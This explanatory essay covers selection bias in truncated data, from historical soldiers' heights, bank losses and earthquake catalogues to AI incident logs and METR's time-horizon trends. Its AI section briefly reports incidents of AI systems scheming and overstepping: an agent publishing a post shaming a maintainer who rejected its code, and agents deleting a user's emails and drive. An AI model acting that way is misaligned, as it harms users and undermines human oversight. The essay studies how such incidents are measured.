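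If the cut-off is at the mean, a rise of 1 cm in the population moves the mean of the men above the cut-off by only 0.36 cm, with a standard error of 0.25 cm. The truncated likelihood estimates the full 1 cm on average, but with a standard error of 1.9 cm. Most of the extra error comes from estimating σ twice.

Some changes in σ remove this advantage. Komlos puts the limit on the change in σ at about 6%, or 4 mm, when σ and the mean move in opposite directions. The spread of human heights usually stays within this limit, even when the mean moves by several centimetres, though this claim comes from background knowledge rather than a cited source. In the earlier example, where the spread widened but the mean score never changed, Komlos and Kim's method would have shown a rise.

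Estimating a level from such data also requires a value for σ. Komlos estimates a population mean of about 161.7 cm from a mean of about 171.5 cm for French soldiers, a minimum of 167.8 cm and the modern σ of 6.86 cm. Using the σ of 8.56 cm that Jacobs and colleagues measured among all conscripts in Drenthe would lower the estimate to about 154.5 cm. Komlos also assumes that French officers rounded men of 61.75 inches up to 62, an assumption that raises his height estimates by about 1 cm.

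### Several histories of British height

These methods have produced contradictory accounts of how heights changed during the British Industrial Revolution. *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (Floud, 2011), a chapter from the book by Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, reports that men's average height rose from the middle of the eighteenth century into the late 1820s and then fell. Komlos reworked the figures in 1993 and instead found a decline between 1770 and 1830. *Optimists or pessimists?* (Cinnirella, 2008) found that nutritional status, as measured by height, fell substantially throughout 1740–1865, except for a partial recovery among men born between 1805 and 1814.

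In *The diminution of the physical stature of the English male population*, Komlos and Küchenhoff (2012) reanalyzed the sample that Floud had originally collected, so the disagreement does not come from different archives. According to Bodenhorn and colleagues, they dated the start of a century-long decline in height to the 1750s. One difference between the analyses is how they combined records from the army and the Royal Marines. The two services had different minimum heights and enforced them differently, and the Marines also had a maximum. Komlos argues that the book's estimates fluctuated unreasonably because it merged the two. He and Küchenhoff weighted the observations to reflect each service's share of servicemen.

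The same thing could happen in an incident database that merges reports from two offices. If the offices use different cut-offs and the share of reports from each changes over time, the merged log can show a trend that is absent from both offices' cases.

One complete record helps check estimates of average British height made from truncated data. In 1798 and 1799, parish constables in Dorset listed all men aged 18 to 45 for a militia ballot and recorded their heights, including those of men too short to serve. Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport (2020), in *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England*, analysed 6,753 of these men. Their mean height was 168.7 cm, very close to Floud, Wachter and Gregory's estimate from truncated military records for men born in the same years. Some of the younger men were still growing, but the married men, nearly all fully grown, averaged only slightly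 more, at 169.3 cm.

This match is a success for the truncated estimates, although it comes from one mostly rural county at a single date. It can't show whether heights were rising or falling, so the Dorset lists don't settle the main dispute, and Jaadla and colleagues make no claim about the trend.

### Who chose to enlist

Bodenhorn and colleagues object that all of these methods correct for the short men whom the army rejected, but not for men of any height who never applied. Britain and, for most of the period, the United States had volunteer armies. If good civilian jobs went disproportionately to tall, healthy men, volunteers would be shorter on average than the population, and the gap would widen in a boom.

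In their model, each man compares what the army would pay him with what he could earn as a civilian, and both may depend on his height. He enlists if the army offers more. The population has a mean height of 66 inches and a standard deviation of 2.5. If each extra inch adds 2 percentage points more to civilian pay than to army pay, the average soldier is nearly half an inch shorter than the average man. With a 4-point difference, he is more than an inch shorter.

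Historians had often tested whether soldiers' heights followed a normal distribution above the minimum height, and treated a pass as evidence that the sample was representative. Bodenhorn and colleagues ran such tests on simulated soldiers from the 4-point model, a sample that is non-random by construction. Even with 50,000 soldiers, a test at the 5% level rejected normality about 5% of the time, the rate expected for a random sample.

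A simpler version of the model makes the reason plain. Suppose that a man's chance of enlisting is proportional to exp(ky), where y is his height and k is negative. Multiplying the normal curve by this factor gives

exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) × exp(ky) ∝ exp(−(y − μ − kσ²)²/(2σ²))

which is another normal curve with the same σ and its mean shifted by kσ². If the chance of enlisting falls by about 15% with each inch, k is −0.16, and with a σ of 2.5 inches the mean shifts by −1 inch. The soldiers are then exactly normal around 65 inches instead of 66. Raising the discard point would not help, because the estimates at every discard point would agree on 65. A settled estimate therefore shows that the log is consistent with some normal population, which need not be the population of interest.

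A constant k does not bias the trend, because it shifts every year's mean by the same amount. But if k changes with the labour market, the reporting probability depends on both score and date, and an earlier section showed that even the sign of the slope is then not identified. There is good reason to think that k changed in this way in army records.

Bodenhorn and colleagues contrast the British series with one from France, which drafted men by lottery. French heights rose almost in a straight line over the period they compare. Between 1804 and 1812 the French series stayed between 163.5 and 163.9 cm, while the British one fell by about 2 cm and recovered just as fast. Adult height reflects about twenty years of growth, so the true mean should hardly change that quickly.

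Another proposed check needs only the logged cases. Men born in the same year, and old enough to have stopped growing, should have the same average height whether they enlisted in 1842 or 1843. In the British data their average heights differed, which suggests that the kind of man who enlisted kept changing. An incident log allows a similar check if it gives the date of each incident and the date it was logged. For incidents from the same month, severity should not depend on when they were logged, unless logging was selective. The check can reveal changing selection, but it doesn't give the corrected trend.

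Military height records don't show what share of men enlisted. In one simulation, where the army imposed minimum heights of 63 or 65 inches, the standard truncated likelihood underestimated the mean by an inch. A selection model came close to the true value when Bodenhorn and colleagues used information on the whole population, including men who did not enlist. Armies' total intakes are often known and censuses give the number of young men, which makes this remedy more practical. It still requires variables that explain enlistment and a model of how they do so.

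### How much of the American decline survived

Army records suggest that Americans became shorter in the decades before the Civil War while incomes rose, which historians call the antebellum puzzle. In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) reviewed the published studies and found that declining heights appear mainly in selected samples.

Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, replied that this review mixed different periods and included groups, such as the wealthy, whose heights nobody expected to fall. They accept that the army's recruits changed. Soldiers born in the same year were up to an inch shorter if they enlisted late in the war, and an observer had noticed the fall in average height by 1869. But they argue that historians can allow for this by comparing only men who enlisted in the same year. Within enlistment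 years, later-born soldiers were still shorter, by 0.26 to 0.82 inches over the birth years covered, although the result for the 426 recruits of 1863 was less clear. They found no significant evidence that this pattern varied between enlistment years, and conclude that selection affected the level of heights but not the trend.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. If later-born men were equally more negatively selected in every enlistment year, the comparison would attribute the whole effect to birth year and show no difference between enlistment years. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2019) reply in *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* that researchers cannot properly estimate mean heights without knowing how men came to be in the sample. Independent evidence does favour a real decline, since Komlos and A'Hearn cite estimates that Americans' food intake fell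 by roughly a tenth.

Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, used census data to account for men who never enlisted. He traced soldiers to their childhood households in the census and drew a random census sample of everyone in the same birth cohorts. He then estimated how enlistment depended on family background and corrected heights for it, using a version of Heckman's two-step method that does not assume normally distributed errors.

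Zimran used each county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860 as the variable that affects enlistment but not height, reasoning that political conviction made men enlist. He also let the reasons for enlisting differ between men old enough to serve in the Civil War and those too young.

Without the correction, men born in 1860 were 1.29 inches shorter than men born in 1832. With it, they were 0.64 inches shorter, and Zimran found that both the remaining decline and the difference between the two estimates were statistically significant. Most of the difference arose where the data switched from one army's records to another's. Men born up to 1846 came from the wartime Union Army, and later cohorts came from the peacetime Regular Army, whose worse conditions attracted shorter men. The corrected figure depends on the vote being unrelated to height once family background is taken into account, and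 no complete record of American heights exists to confirm it.

### Bank losses that reach the news

Banks and their regulators want to know how often frauds, lawsuits and system failures cause very large losses. A single bank has few such losses, so analysts use commercial databases of losses that became public. Journalists, courts and regulators are more likely to reveal larger losses, but there is no fixed amount above which a loss becomes public.

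Patrick de Fontnouvelle and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston treated each loss as having its own unobserved cut-off, drawn at random. Let y be the logarithm of a loss in excess of the logarithm of $1 million. They assumed that y is exponential with mean m, and that the cut-offs, on the same scale, follow a logistic distribution with median τ and spread s. A loss enters the database if it exceeds its own cut-off, so

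density of a public loss ∝ exp(−y/m) / (1 + exp(−(y − τ)/s))

The denominator is large for small losses, most of which stay private, and close to 1 for the largest, nearly all of which become public. The largest losses therefore determine m, and the shortage of smaller losses relative to that exponential curve determines τ and s. Maximum likelihood estimates all three parameters together.

The correction can be large. Suppose that m is 0.7, that half of all $10 million losses become public, and that s is also 0.7. The public losses then have a mean y of 1.48, more than twice the true value. An analyst who used 1.48 as m would conclude that 0.9% of losses above $1 million exceed $1 billion, when the true share is 0.005%.

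The recovery depends on outside knowledge that the distribution is exponential and that reporting levels off for very large losses. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the upper ends of distributions, supports the exponential shape. If the chance of publicity instead kept growing in proportion to exp(ky), the public losses would still be exponential, with 1/m reduced by k, and no one could tell the difference from the data. This is the same problem as in the enlistment example, except that here the selection distorts the scale instead of the mean.

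In a later study, de Fontnouvelle, Eric Rosengren and John Jordan analysed losses that six large international banks had recorded internally, and found results consistent with those from public data. This partly confirms the earlier results, because internal records do not depend on publicity. But six banks have few of the extreme losses that matter most, and the study compared the distribution of losses without testing a trend over time.

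### Earthquakes hidden by earthquakes

The detection threshold of an earthquake catalogue, meaning the smallest magnitude its network can detect, can change within minutes. After a large earthquake, shaking from it and its first aftershocks masks smaller ones, so the threshold jumps, then falls back over hours or days. Seismologists want to know the ratio of small to large earthquakes during this period because some have proposed that a rising share of large ones warns of a bigger earthquake to come. Missing small earthquakes would make that share appear to rise even if it had not changed.

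Earthquake magnitudes are nearly exponentially distributed, so their mean excess over a level, m, is about the same at every level. It is about 0.43, which means that earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. Seismologists usually report the b-value, which equals 0.43/m and is therefore about 1. Suppose half the events in a catalogue come from a period when the network detected everything above magnitude 3, and half from a period when it detected everything above magnitude 2. An analyst who assumes a cut-off of 2 throughout will find a mean excess of 0.93 and a b-value of 0.47.

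Nicholas van der Elst's 2021 estimator, b-positive, does not require knowing the cut-off. It takes the difference between each recorded magnitude and the one before it, and keeps only the positive differences. If the earlier earthquake had magnitude M and the cut-off has not since risen above M, the catalogue includes every later event larger than M. The mean excess over M is m for any M, so the average positive difference estimates m, even if the cut-off was different for every pair. In the example, the positive differences within each period average 0.43, which gives a b-value of 1. Negative differences would not work, because some of the smaller later events are missing from the catalogue.

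The earlier event's magnitude serves as a known cut-off, always at or above the unknown one. This method applies Trussell and Wachter's idea of discarding data up to a safe level to each pair separately. It loses about half the differences when the unknown cut-off is steady, which makes the standard error about 40% larger. Van der Elst also drops the smallest positive differences because catalogues round magnitudes.

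The method assumes that successive magnitudes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. With normally distributed noise, the average excess over M shrinks as M rises, so a change in the cut-off would still affect the result. Seismologists have evidence for the exponential law from long quiet periods in which their networks detect nearly everything above a low magnitude, but no incident log has a comparable period. The estimator recovers only the scale of the distribution, not how many smaller events went unrecorded.

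Missed aftershocks, unlike rejected recruits, leave traces, because seismometers record continuously. Seismologists can search old recordings for waveforms that resemble those of known earthquakes, and they find many events missing from the original catalogue. These searches still miss small events in the first minutes after a large shock, when the bias is worst. For those minutes, researchers know what is missing only in simulated catalogues.

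## AI incident logs

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who compiled a log of AI incidents, still have the raw material from which they picked their cases, much as the seismologists do. They searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. For the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A fast, cheap language model screened out 94.6% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 posts from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

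The log contains 65 incidents from the first 32 days and 319 from the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold.

### What the score measures

Under the scoring instructions, a post's score reflects "the overall strength and credibility of the evidence" that scheming or something close to it really happened. A post without a transcript should get 0, however alarming its claim. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible. A 5 requires clear evidence that makes scheming the more likely explanation, though the behaviour may be minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

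Severity affects the score only from that point up. A 6 is for strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity, a 7 requires significant misalignment or notable covertness, and an 8 requires something more severe or more clearly strategic. The model rates harm separately, and that rating does not affect the cut-off. The log can therefore include a lie about saving a file if it is well documented, and omit a disaster that is badly documented.

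A rising mean score would show that posts had become more convincing. That could happen because AI systems schemed more blatantly, or because users started sharing whole transcripts instead of cropped screenshots.

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Only one incident scored 8. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

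High scores are rare partly because the instructions tell the model that scores of 7 and above should be uncommon and that it should choose the lower score when in doubt. The researchers usually represent an incident by its highest-scoring post, which creates a small upward bias because an incident that many people posted about has more chances of a high score.

The scoring was at least consistent over time. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the researchers must have scored the October posts in retrospect, with the same model as the March ones. They also tested the model on 52 posts using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 between the model and the consensus of two human experts, and 0.70 between the two experts.

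However, 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate, and even a small one matters when more than 99% of the screened posts belong below the cut-off. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

### What a 4.9-fold rise implies

Suppose that scores are normally distributed, that σ and the cut-off are constant, and that the same number of cases occurs every month. The logged share must then have risen 4.9-fold. If it rose from 1% to 4.9%, the mean moved from 2.33σ below the cut-off to 1.65σ below it, a rise of 0.67σ. If it rose from 10% to 49%, the mean moved from 1.28σ below the cut-off to 0.03σ below it, a rise of 1.26σ. The shift is smaller when the log records only the far tail, because the number of cases there grows by a larger factor for a given rise in the mean.

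Other changes could have produced the same counts. The next table is based on the assumption that 6,500 cases occurred in the first month and 1% of them entered the log.

| What changed | Cases in the last month | Rise in the mean | Fall in the effective cut-off | Logged in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 6,500 | 0.67σ | 0 | 319 |
| Exposure only | 31,900 | 0 | 0 | 319 |
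| Cut-off only | 6,500 | 0 | 0.67σ | 319 |
| All three | 11,150 | 0.21σ | 0.21σ | 319 |

The study provides one real denominator, the number of posts that passed the first screening, which rose from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. The share of these posts that became logged incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.60%. If the noise is normally distributed, this increase requires a shift of 0.35σ, about half the shift required with a constant number of cases and a starting share of 1%.

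Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47% a month. After they controlled for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, growth was still about 27% a month, far more than chance would explain. Increased posting about AI therefore does not account for all of the log's growth.

But posts are a poor measure of exposure. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, appeared in November 2025, and several new coding models followed before March. If people ran 4.9 times as many agents and each run was as likely as before to end in a logged incident, the log would show the same increase. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the number of runs, and they list wider use, changed reporting habits and a growing propensity to scheme as possible explanations.

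A lower effective cut-off could explain the rise, even though the formal cut-off stayed at 5. Better documentation is a more likely cause than greater willingness to post, because a full transcript can raise a score from 4 to 5 without any change in what the AI system did. If users had only become more willing to post, most of the extra posts would have been weak and the share scoring at least 5 would have fallen, but it nearly tripled.

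Publicity could have had a similar effect. One incident, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers merged these into one incident, but that does not remove posts from other users who shared their own transcripts because of the story. The search terms may also favour recent incidents, since they include the names of products that did not exist when the period began.

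Later figures do not continue the trend. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, the study's successor, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. July's count was therefore close to that of the study's last month, and June's was about half that. If the count had grown by 47% a month, it would have reached about 2,000 by July. Incidents may have levelled off, or the observatory may have changed how it searches or scores, and monthly totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

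### What the scores imply about the unlogged posts

The counts by score allow a rough test of the normal model. The 698 incidents are 0.38% of the screened posts, so 4.5, the lower edge of a score of 5, is 2.67σ above the mean. The 182 incidents scoring 6 or more are 0.10%, so 5.5 is 3.09σ above the mean. One point on the scale is therefore about 0.42σ, which makes σ about 2.4 points and the mean about −1.8. A negative mean is possible if a score of 0 covers everything from slightly irrelevant to completely irrelevant.

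An analyst who had only the 698 scores and fitted a truncated normal distribution to them would estimate that 24% of the population scores at least 5, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to nearly 50%. The true share of the screened posts is about 0.5%. Yet the best-fitting distribution, which has a mean of about 3.65 and a σ of about 1.2, reproduces the counts closely, with 515, 156, 25 and 2 incidents where the log has 516, 152, 29 and 1.

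The likely reason is that the screened posts are a mixture. Most are probably jokes, complaints and ordinary errors that score close to 0, and a much smaller group are serious reports. Truncated regression fits a single bell curve to the scores above the cut-off, and that curve may describe the serious reports but miss the other posts. The instruction to keep high scores uncommon also thins the upper tail, which makes σ look smaller. A good fit above the cut-off is therefore not evidence that the curve is right below it.

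Opus 4.6 scored every screened post, but the published log includes only those above the threshold. A monthly table of all ten scores would show how the whole distribution changed, with no need to estimate it.

Even monthly counts of the logged scores would help distinguish greater exposure from a higher mean, but the paper does not provide them or repeat the analysis with a cut-off of 6. If only exposure had grown, incidents at every score would have multiplied by the same factor, whereas a rise in the mean would have made higher scores grow faster. With a σ of 2.4 points and a shift of 0.35σ, each extra point would raise the growth factor by about 16%. That is too small to detect reliably with 698 incidents, because the standard error would be about 20%. With a σ of 1.2 points and 24% of cases above the cut-off, each extra point would roughly double the growth factor, which would be easy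 to see.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harmful events involving AI, built mostly from news reports. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the scheming incidents they had identified.

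The database has a written inclusion rule, but the rule does not use a score. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

- Did a specific event occur?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Did the event cause harm, or nearly do so?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The harm has to go beyond ordinary inconvenience. A court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, while a chatbot outage that affects thousands of users normally does not. Editors may depart from the rules when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

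The rule therefore works as a reporting probability rather than a sharp cut-off, and it has probably changed over time. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database's criteria are still constantly being refined after eight years. The October 2026 version of the guide covers new and actively revised records but does not require editors to reassess every old one.

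The database keeps one class of rejected material, hazards that have not yet led to a harmful event, in a separate category called "issues". These include theoretical attacks and general concerns, so their number is weak evidence of how many mild incidents went unlogged.

Most of the selection happens before an editor sees a case. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, create a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definitions. The biases at these stages multiply. If each filter lets through half of the cases, 1.6% reach the database. If each lets through 65%, 7.5% do, nearly five times as many. Modest improvements at every stage could produce a rise as large as the one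 in the scheming study.

Reporting may also have become less complete. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, so incident counts would understate the growth in harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also notes that databases based on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and Atherton and McGregor add that spectacular events are likely to be over-represented.

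If the preference for spectacular events has itself changed over time, the logged cases do not identify even the direction of the trend.

Several papers propose ways to allow for these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides incident counts by measures of AI use in each field and corrects for reporting delays, which make recent counts too low. It also uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from surges of attention. This last adjustment may remove part of a real increase, because severe incidents also lead people to search.

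*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating an E-value. This is the strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR the formula is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The E-value makes a trend over time look more robust than it is. A 4.9-fold rise gives an E-value of 9.3, but a 4.9-fold rise in the probability of reporting would explain the whole increase. This is because the "cause" in a trend is the date, and a change in reporting can coincide with the date exactly.

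*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer log that collects public disclosures about failures of AI agents, does not estimate a trend. It warns that its counts depend on who publishes disclosures. One independent research site supplies the largest share of its entries.

### Severity ratings in the MIT tracker

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores to the AI Incident Database, which has none. A language model rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten types of harm, but only after the database's editors have admitted it. The database has no minimum rating for inclusion, and it contains negligible incidents as well as severe ones. A truncated regression that used the lowest rating as its cut-off would therefore misrepresent how incidents were selected.

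In the tracker's category of toxic and malicious content, MIT finds fewer incidents rated negligible in severity each year over seven years. Severity may have increased, but journalists may also have become less likely to cover mild cases, such as rude chatbots. MIT also reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This count can rise simply because the database received more incidents of every kind.

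The ratings are also noisy. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently assessed ten incidents, giving 100 severity ratings each. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31. Random rating errors would not bias a fitted trend, because the ratings do not decide which incidents enter the data. Switching to a new model partway through the series could bias the trend if the new model gave higher or lower ratings than the old one. The team plans to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database with a newer model.

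An analyst could keep only incidents rated 4 or 5, assuming that nearly all of these reach the news. That assumption is more plausible for a death linked to a popular chatbot than for a large loss inside a private company. The cut-off would also leave only two possible ratings, too few to estimate the noise scale well.

### News stories in the OECD monitor

The OECD runs a much larger monitor based on news stories from Event Registry. In July 2026 it listed about 16,358 incidents and hazards. An AI system sorts the stories into incidents, hazards and "complementary information", so the monitor's rule uses categories rather than a numerical score.

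These categories are broad. OECD's hazard category, for example, includes an open letter in which economists and technology leaders warned about job losses. Entries also vary in how many incidents they cover. A single entry in the monitor, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the more than 300 incidents in the Loss of Control Observatory's July figures.

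News dates can also distort a trend, because they show when the public learned of a practice, which may be long after it began. For example, an entry from July 2026 concerns facial recognition and risk scoring of visitors at Madison Square Garden, which became public through a database leak, according to the OECD. If many old practices come to light in one year, a trend based on news dates will rise that year even if nothing new has happened.

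### Legal reporting thresholds

Mandatory reports could eventually provide a better record because they do not depend on a journalist's interest. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require incident reporting, but McGregor notes that the requirements apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the EU rules require serious incidents to be reported within 2 to 15 days.

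Neither law has yet produced a data series that could be used to estimate a trend. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale did not exist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress that month, would define the kinds of incident and work towards federal reporting.

A legal threshold is public and changes less often than an editor's judgement, but companies must interpret its wording. Since the duties cover only the most serious cases, the official record will omit milder ones. Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". Dated counts of these would give regulators a rough idea of what lies below the threshold.

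Companies have a reason not to keep such records, because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction. The legal risk of documenting a harm increases with its severity, so the reporting probability in companies' own records might fall as severity rises. That would break the assumption that a severe case is at least as likely to be recorded as a mild one.

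### Which log suits truncated regression

| Log | Score that decides inclusion | Sharp, known cut-off | Stable rule | Record of cases below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming study | Mainly strength of evidence, 0 to 9 | Yes, at 5 | Yes, for five months | All scored; monthly totals published for the first and last months |
| AI Incident Database | None | No | No | Only "issues", which are not mild incidents |
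| MIT tracker | None; severity rated afterwards | No | No, it depends on the database | Same as the database |
| OECD monitor | None; AI assigns categories | No | Depends on news coverage | Hazards and complementary information |
| EU and California reports | Legal definition of seriousness | Known, but not numerical | No series yet | Not part of the duty |

Only the scheming study applies a known, sharp cut-off to a score. Truncated regression could estimate a trend from its logged scores and their dates, but this would be a trend in the strength of evidence in posts on X, not in the severity of AI behaviour. The estimate would also be imprecise, because the scores are integers and all but one of the incidents score 5, 6 or 7. The researchers can get a better estimate from the full set of scores, which they already have.

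The other logs lack information about how incidents are selected. MIT says patterns in its data are only indicative and need further analysis, because reporting is voluntary. The counts of AI use and random samples of rejected reports recommended earlier would be more useful here than a more sophisticated estimator.

### Severity as a proxy for capability

Even a perfect record of severity would be a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Harm depends on the system's abilities, on the access people give it and on the safeguards around it. If the three effects add up, the trend in severity is

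β = capability effect + access effect − safeguard effect

Suppose growing capability adds 0.5 points a year to severity, wider access adds 0.3, and better safeguards remove 0.8. Severity would stay flat even though capability was rising. If only access grew, severity would rise with no change in capability.

Greater capability can also reduce harm. In one incident from the scheming study, a user asked Antigravity, a Google coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs. A more capable system would probably have understood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the more severe harms in their log are hard to attribute to strategic scheming, because misunderstood instructions could also explain them.

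The size of a loss often depends on what the system controlled. An AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury gave tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. The same mistake by an agent with a smaller budget would have been a minor incident.

The kinds of incident have also changed. MIT reports that from 2021 to 2025 the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. The loss from a scam depends on whom the criminal targets as well as on how good the fake is, so a trend in losses partly measures criminal behaviour.

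Safeguards affect which events enter a log. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not. If manufacturers install better automatic shutdowns, the database will record fewer dangerous movements even if they are as common as before.

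## AI evaluation records

An evaluator sets the tasks and can record failures as well as successes, so an evaluation measures capability more directly than an incident log does. The best-known series comes from METR, a research nonprofit that gives AI models software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time these people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

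Selection can still affect such a series, because METR measures only some models and a trend line may use only the best of those.

### From test runs to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts, whether it succeeds or fails. For each model they then fit the curve

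chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and k sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Finally, they regress log h on the release date by least squares. In 2025 this gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The first step does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out, so nothing in it forces the horizons to grow exponentially.

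Leaving out failed runs can greatly overstate a model's ability. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which makes k about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 8% of 16-hour tasks. In twelve attempts at such tasks it would succeed once on average, and someone who saw only the successes would credit it with 16 hours. More attempts would produce longer successes even if the model stayed the same. METR publishes its raw data, so this step needs no truncation correction.

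The human times leave out failures. For the main set of tasks, Kwa and colleagues used only the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. An attempt that a person abandons after five hours is a censored observation, because it shows only that the person needed more than five hours. METR (2026) explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and accepts that counting failures as censored would lengthen the measured task times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to its logarithm, which does not change the slope. The slope would change if the correction grew with task length, for instance because stronger people had taken on the harder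 tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test that with the public data.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between the two newer estimates.

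Equal steps in log time are also not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The November doubling time applies to mostly software tasks, and the longest horizons in the update, up to 27 hours, come from new tasks whose answers can be checked. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement by having them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar on this kind of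 task, while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Which models METR measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. METR tries to test notable releases but has limited capacity. It gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, METR publishes the result, so a low score does not keep a measured model off the page.

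The page names some of the unmeasured models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and their release dates are public, so the unmeasured models are not strictly truncated either. An analyst could use their scores on other benchmarks to estimate the missing horizons, or to model how METR chooses what to test.

A second selection took place when METR changed its task suite and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available or needed different software, and METR left out others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were "unlikely to change the estimated trend". METR classed 17 of the original 33 models as state of the art, and 11 of the 14. The last reason for leaving models out makes sense only if the trend is meant to describe the best models, because in a regression on all models a weak model affects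 the line as much as a strong one.

### Selection by record

Suppose a trend includes a model only if its horizon is longer than every earlier model's. The threshold is then the previous record, which rises with the trend. A model is more likely to exceed this threshold if it is unusually good for its date, so the noise in the selected models' horizons is positive on average.

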